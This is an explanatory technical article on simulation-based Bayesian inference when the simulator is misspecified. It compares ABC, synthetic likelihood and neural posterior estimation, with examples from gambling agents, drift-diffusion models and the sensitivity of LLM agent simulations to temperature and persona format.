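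The Alignment Auditor uses 2,048 weights, far too many for this method, but an auditor might need only three, for example on toxicity, helpfulness and length. She could train copies of the baseline model with known combinations of these weights and estimate how the outputs depend on the weights. Mandyam and colleagues note that other density estimators could replace the kernels, and neural likelihood estimation is an obvious candidate. The copies would need the same training procedure as the audited model, including the same penalty strength. Otherwise, a model trained with a weak penalty could look like one trained with a large weight on toxicity.

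## When the simulator does not match the agent

If an auditor uses the wrong penalty strength when training copies of a model, her simulator is misspecified, because no reward weight makes the copies behave like the audited model. Every method described so far would still return a posterior, but the posteriors can differ greatly between methods.

### One log, several wrong answers

Suppose the simulated gambler has r = 1 and a choice precision b of 2, but presses a random button one time in five. It gambles about 80% of the time in 10,000 choices between the gamble and a sure 4, and about 90% of the time in another 10,000 between the gamble and a sure 2. The analyst knows r, and her simulator does not include random presses, so she can adjust only b.

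| Source of the estimate | b | Gambles against a sure 4 | Gambles against a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent, with random presses | 2 | 80% | 90% |
| ABC, straight-line distance | 1.20 | 77% | 97% |
| Exact likelihood | 0.87 | 70% | 93% |
| Synthetic likelihood | 0.84 | 70% | 93% |
| First total only | 1.39 | 80% | 98% |
| Second total only | 0.73 | 68% | 90% |

Rejection ABC keeps the parameter values whose simulations come closest to the log, even if none match it well, so its estimate depends on the chosen distance. The exact likelihood peaks at a different value because an agent that gambles 97% of the time would almost never take the sure payment 1,000 times in 10,000. Both likelihoods give a standard error of about 0.01, so their intervals are far from the real value of 2. A longer log would only make these intervals narrower.

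The disagreement can be larger. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on a series of 100 numbers. In the analyst's simulator, each number is a random shock plus θ times the previous shock, with θ between −1 and 1. The simulated series has a variance of 1 + θ², and neighbouring numbers have a covariance of θ. The real series came from a process with changing volatility, a variance of 0.0007 and no covariance between neighbours. No θ can match the real variance, because the simulated variance is always at least 1, but θ = 0 comes closest and also matches the covariance.

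The ABC posterior was centred on zero. Synthetic likelihood produced several peaks away from zero, and neural likelihood estimation (NLE) put its posterior at the edge of the allowed range. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) did well, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the behaviour of the two neural methods is hard to predict. They also report that regression adjustment can move an ABC posterior away from the least bad parameter value.

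Synthetic likelihood goes wrong here because it measures a mismatch relative to the spread of the simulated summaries, and that spread grows as θ moves away from zero. Under the formulas in *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (Frazier, Nott and Drovandi, 2021), the real summaries are 7.1 standard deviations from the simulated average at θ = 0 and 6.3 at θ = 1. The absolute mismatch is larger at θ = 1, but the synthetic likelihood there is about 50 times as high. With 1,000 observations instead of 100, it would be about 10²¹ times as high. In a milder example, Frazier and colleagues found a single peak near zero with 100 observations, but two well-separated peaks and little probability at zero with 1,000.

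A further problem with an NPE network is that it is trained only on logs that the simulator can produce. For the gambler, those logs pair 80% on the first menu with 98% on the second, or 68% with 90%. Training does not determine what the network returns for a log that pairs 80% with 90%. It could return 1.39, 0.73 or something else, with the narrow interval that 20,000 choices would normally justify. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, contrasts this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which would at least return the posterior of the wrong model, centred on 0.87. The network's answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

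### Why recovery tests and calibration still pass

The analyst's method would do very well in her recovery test, because her simulated gamblers never press random buttons and 20,000 choices are plenty to estimate b for such gamblers. It would also pass simulation-based calibration (SBC), because the logs used in SBC come from the same simulator. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about a network's validation loss, which measures performance only on data from the assumed simulator.

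In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) showed that a small mismatch between the simulator and the data can distort the estimates of a network that has passed these checks. They first trained an NPE network on the drift-diffusion model and tested it on simulated logs of 200 trials. Its errors closely matched those of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and SBC showed no bias.

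They then trained a similar network for experiments with two conditions and added a single stray trial to representative logs of 200 trials. The stray response time ranged from 0.01 to 25 seconds, and the choice was random. Stray times under a second lowered the estimated non-decision time, because in the model it must be shorter than every response time. The other responses then appeared to contain more deliberation, which raised the estimated distance between the boundaries. Longer stray times mainly lowered the estimated drift rate.

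In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the 100 trials in one condition. Replacing just one trial severely distorted the estimates. When several responses were 0.01 seconds, the network returned negative non-decision times, which are impossible.

A simpler experiment suggests that errors can come from the model rather than the network. Wu and colleagues trained a network to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Adding a stray value of 100 to 20 observations moves the estimate from the exact formula by 100/22, or about 4.5, and the network's estimate moved in the same way. The network had correctly learned the posterior of a model that does not allow for stray values.

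### Training on contaminated simulations

Wu and colleagues addressed this by adding stray trials to the training data. In each simulated log, about 10% of trials had a random choice and a response time drawn from a separate distribution, and the network was trained to estimate the parameters behind the other 90%. A Cauchy distribution restricted to positive values, which produces many short times and a few extremely long ones, worked best overall. With it, the estimates held up until about 25% of the trials in one condition were stray. A uniform distribution from 0 to 20 seconds worked better against long stray times but failed at a lower proportion of short ones.

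On clean data, the Cauchy-trained network was 12% to 24% less accurate than the standard network, depending on the parameter. Its posteriors were also wider. For the non-decision time, the efficiency loss was 43%, so the posterior variance was roughly 75% larger. Training with fewer stray trials reduced these drawbacks but also made the network less robust.

The robust network also did better than the standard one on real data from three people, who each judged the brightness of images about 4,000 times when told to be fast and about 4,000 times when told to be accurate. People told to be fast should need less evidence, so their boundaries should be closer together. The standard network's estimates from the raw data did not show this pattern, because very fast responses inflated the estimated distance between the boundaries in the speed condition. The robust network's estimates did show it,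 and they hardly changed when Wu and colleagues removed responses faster than 0.2 seconds or slower than 2.5 seconds.

The true parameters of these people are unknown, so the expected pattern is only indirect evidence. The analyst also has to guess roughly what stray trials look like. In an AI agent's log, they might be cached replies or timeouts, which a network trained on careless human responses may not handle well.

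### Twenty-five agents at the wrong temperature

A simulator can also be wrong in a single setting. *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats simulation with many language-model agents as sampling from a posterior over the population's parameters. It supports this view with experiments on a stylised population of 25 agents that follow a known mixture of strategies.

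The paper measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the distance between the observed and true mixtures fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100. At a temperature of 3, it was 0.057. More rounds could not remove that error, because the observed mixture was converging to a different mixture from the true one.

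Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If an agent chooses two strategies 60% and 40% of the time at temperature 1, it chooses them 53% and 47% of the time at temperature 3. The distance between the two mixtures stays at 0.07 however long the agent plays.

The SBC results were even clearer. The paper summarises each histogram of ranks with a chi-squared statistic, the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over the bins. A value above 16.92 fails the test at the 5% level. The statistic was between 5.2 and 9.9 with the correct temperature, and between 1,571 and 1,727 with the wrong one.

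The experimenters could detect the error because they knew the true setting. An analyst with a real log may not know what temperature the developer used. If she assumed a temperature of 3 and used it both to simulate and to interpret logs, SBC would pass.

### The same persona in another format

When the simulator is a language model, even the layout of the prompt can cause a mismatch. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had language models reproduce standard models of how opinions spread, and found that minor changes in wording or whitespace affected the results.

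Newer models have the same problem. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, and was written in different formats. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier position paper by the same group, describes these as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list and a table, all intended to have the same meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list.

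| Model | Largest change in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 points |

An estimator trained on personas written as bullet lists could easily give wrong estimates for an agent whose persona is a paragraph. If that agent cooperates 98% of the time, the estimator might attribute this to concern for the other player, even though the agent's prompt was to maximise its own payoff. Varying the persona format during training should help, but only with formats similar to those included.

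Tests against scripted opponents can understate the problem. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies and 75.2 points against another copy of itself. The players respond to each other, so a small initial difference can grow. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the change was 8.8 points smaller against a copy than against the fixed strategies. The weights inferred from behaviour also differ between games, so a correction developed in one setting may not work in another.

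### Detecting a mismatch

A posterior predictive check would reveal the gambler's random presses in the long log. A b of 0.87 predicts gambles on 70% of first-menu choices, with a sampling error of half a percentage point, but the observed rate is 80%. With only 20 choices per menu, the check would pass, because the same b predicts 14 gambles, give or take two, and the log would contain about 16.

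The check can also miss a mismatch, even in a very long log. If the log contained only the first menu, a b of 1.39 would match the 80% exactly, so no test of that total could reveal that the real value is 2. Kelly and colleagues call such a model compatible because some parameter value reproduces the expected summaries.

ABC can show two further signs of a mismatch. With both menus, the acceptance rate drops sharply as the tolerance falls towards eight percentage points, because no value of b brings the expected totals closer to the log than that. Different versions of ABC may also give different answers. Kelly and colleagues list both signs among the known diagnostics.

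For neural methods, analysts can check whether the real data look unusual compared with the simulations. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which adds the average similarity of data points within each of two samples and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) uses SBC and recovery tests on simulated data, and this measure and posterior predictive checks on its real dataset.

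The comparison usually uses summaries learned by a network, and these may leave out the evidence of a mismatch. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) tested this by estimating two means, for which two summaries are enough. A network with two summaries revealed wrong priors but not errors in the noise. Errors in both the noise and the simulator became visible with four summaries. A network trained to estimate the gambler's b could likewise reduce the two totals to one number, and the impossible pair of 80% and 90% might then give a number that an ordinary gambler could also produce.

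### Modelling the error

If the analyst knows what is missing from the simulator, she can add it. When she adds a rate of random presses as a second parameter, she estimates from the gambler's two totals that b is 1.9 and the rate is 20%, both close to the true values. But fitting two parameters to two totals leaves no data for testing the new model, so she would need a third menu to test it.

When she doesn't know what is missing, she can add an adjustment γ to each summary:

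observed summary = simulated summary + γ

A prior that favours values near zero keeps the adjustments small unless the log contains evidence for larger ones. In a robust version of synthetic likelihood, γ shifts the average of each summary, and a large estimate of γ for a summary shows that the simulator cannot reproduce it. A robust version of NPE assumes that each summary has either a tiny error or a large one. It samples corrected summaries that the simulator could have produced and passes them to the network.

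*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* tested this on a model with one parameter that produces only positive numbers. In the real data, 5% of the values were contamination centred on −1, so no parameter value could reproduce the smallest observation. Simulations from the prior also varied so much that training was difficult. The paper's own method therefore combines the error model with training on simulations close to the real data, chosen by either a short ABC run or decision trees. Each method had 20,000 simulations for each of 100 datasets.

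| Method | 95% intervals containing the target | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| NPE | 0% | 1.01 |
| NPE with error model | 30% | 5.29 |
| NPE trained near the log | 17–19% | 0.40–0.46 |
| Both | 85–98% | 0.07–0.09 |

The target of 0.789 was the value that best matched the mean and variance of the contaminated data. Covering this value shows that a method found the best fit to those two summaries, but it does not show that the method recovered the parameter that generated the uncontaminated 95% of the data.

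In a second experiment, the target was the true value. The data were six related series with a small constant drift that the model did not include. The true noise level was 0.1. Standard NPE's intervals contained it every time, but the average error was 0.40 and the typical error was 0.49, the same as ignoring the data and drawing from the prior, which was uniform between 0 and 1. The combined method with ABC had an error of 0.00 to two decimal places.

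The estimate also depends on which part of a mismatch the error model treats as error. For the gambler, lowering the predicted second total by 8.5 points gives a b of 1.39, and raising the first by 12.5 points gives 0.73. Recovering the true b of 2 requires lowering both, by about 8 and 10 points, so a prior that favours few or small adjustments tends to lead to a wrong value. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns the error model from real observations whose parameters are unknown. More such observations could make the description of the mismatch more accurate, but they would not show which b is correct.

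Training on simulations with added noise has similar limits. *MA-SBI* (2026) scores methods by how much of the gap to an ideal reference they close. Adding noise closed 97% of the gap on an epidemic model and 99% on a drift-diffusion model, where the mismatch was small. On two harder problems, it closed 20% of the gap in one and widened it by 21% in the other.

### Robust summaries and weaker updating

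The analyst can also drop summaries that the simulator cannot reproduce, or replace them with more robust ones, such as the median response time, which hardly changes when one response is extremely fast. Kelly and colleagues describe a method that learns summaries to predict the parameters and to look alike in real and simulated data. Matching the summaries in this way can remove useful evidence. In the gambler's case, dropping the second total would make the remaining data fit perfectly at 1.39, but it would also remove the only sign of the random presses.

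The analyst can also give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below one. This widens the posterior but leaves the peak of the likelihood where it was. The gambler's interval around 0.87 would reach 2 only if the analyst treated 20,000 choices as roughly eight. Frazier and colleagues prove that this kind of tempering does not correct the misplaced peaks of synthetic likelihood.

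Many robust methods also lose the main advantage of amortised inference. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that these methods often use the observed data during training or fit an additional error model. An analyst with a thousand logs might then have to repeat some of this training or fitting for each log.

### Calibrating on real runs

Unlike the other remedies, calibration uses real runs with known parameters. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) first trains an NPE network on many simulations. It then uses a small set of real observations with known parameters to learn how to correct the network's posterior. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the simulator is wrong. The paper reports that this was more robust than standard methods on synthetic and real tasks.

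A small calibration set does not guarantee success. *MA-SBI* gave a simpler method 500 calibration cases with known parameters. The method closed the whole gap on the epidemic model, which has two parameters and a posterior with one peak. It scored −28% on a problem with two peaks, because its estimates fell between the peaks, and −425% on a problem with five parameters, apparently because it overfitted the calibration cases.

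An analyst with access to an AI agent can run it under known instructions or train copies with known rewards, whereas psychologists cannot set a person's risk aversion. She can then repeat SBC, using logs from the real agent and inferring the parameters with her simulator. This would expose a wrong temperature or a missing lapse rate. If she uses instructions rather than trained copies, the test measures only how well she can infer the instruction. The runs should use the deployed agent's prompt format, temperature and type of partner. Otherwise, a correction based on them may also fail to match the deployed agent.
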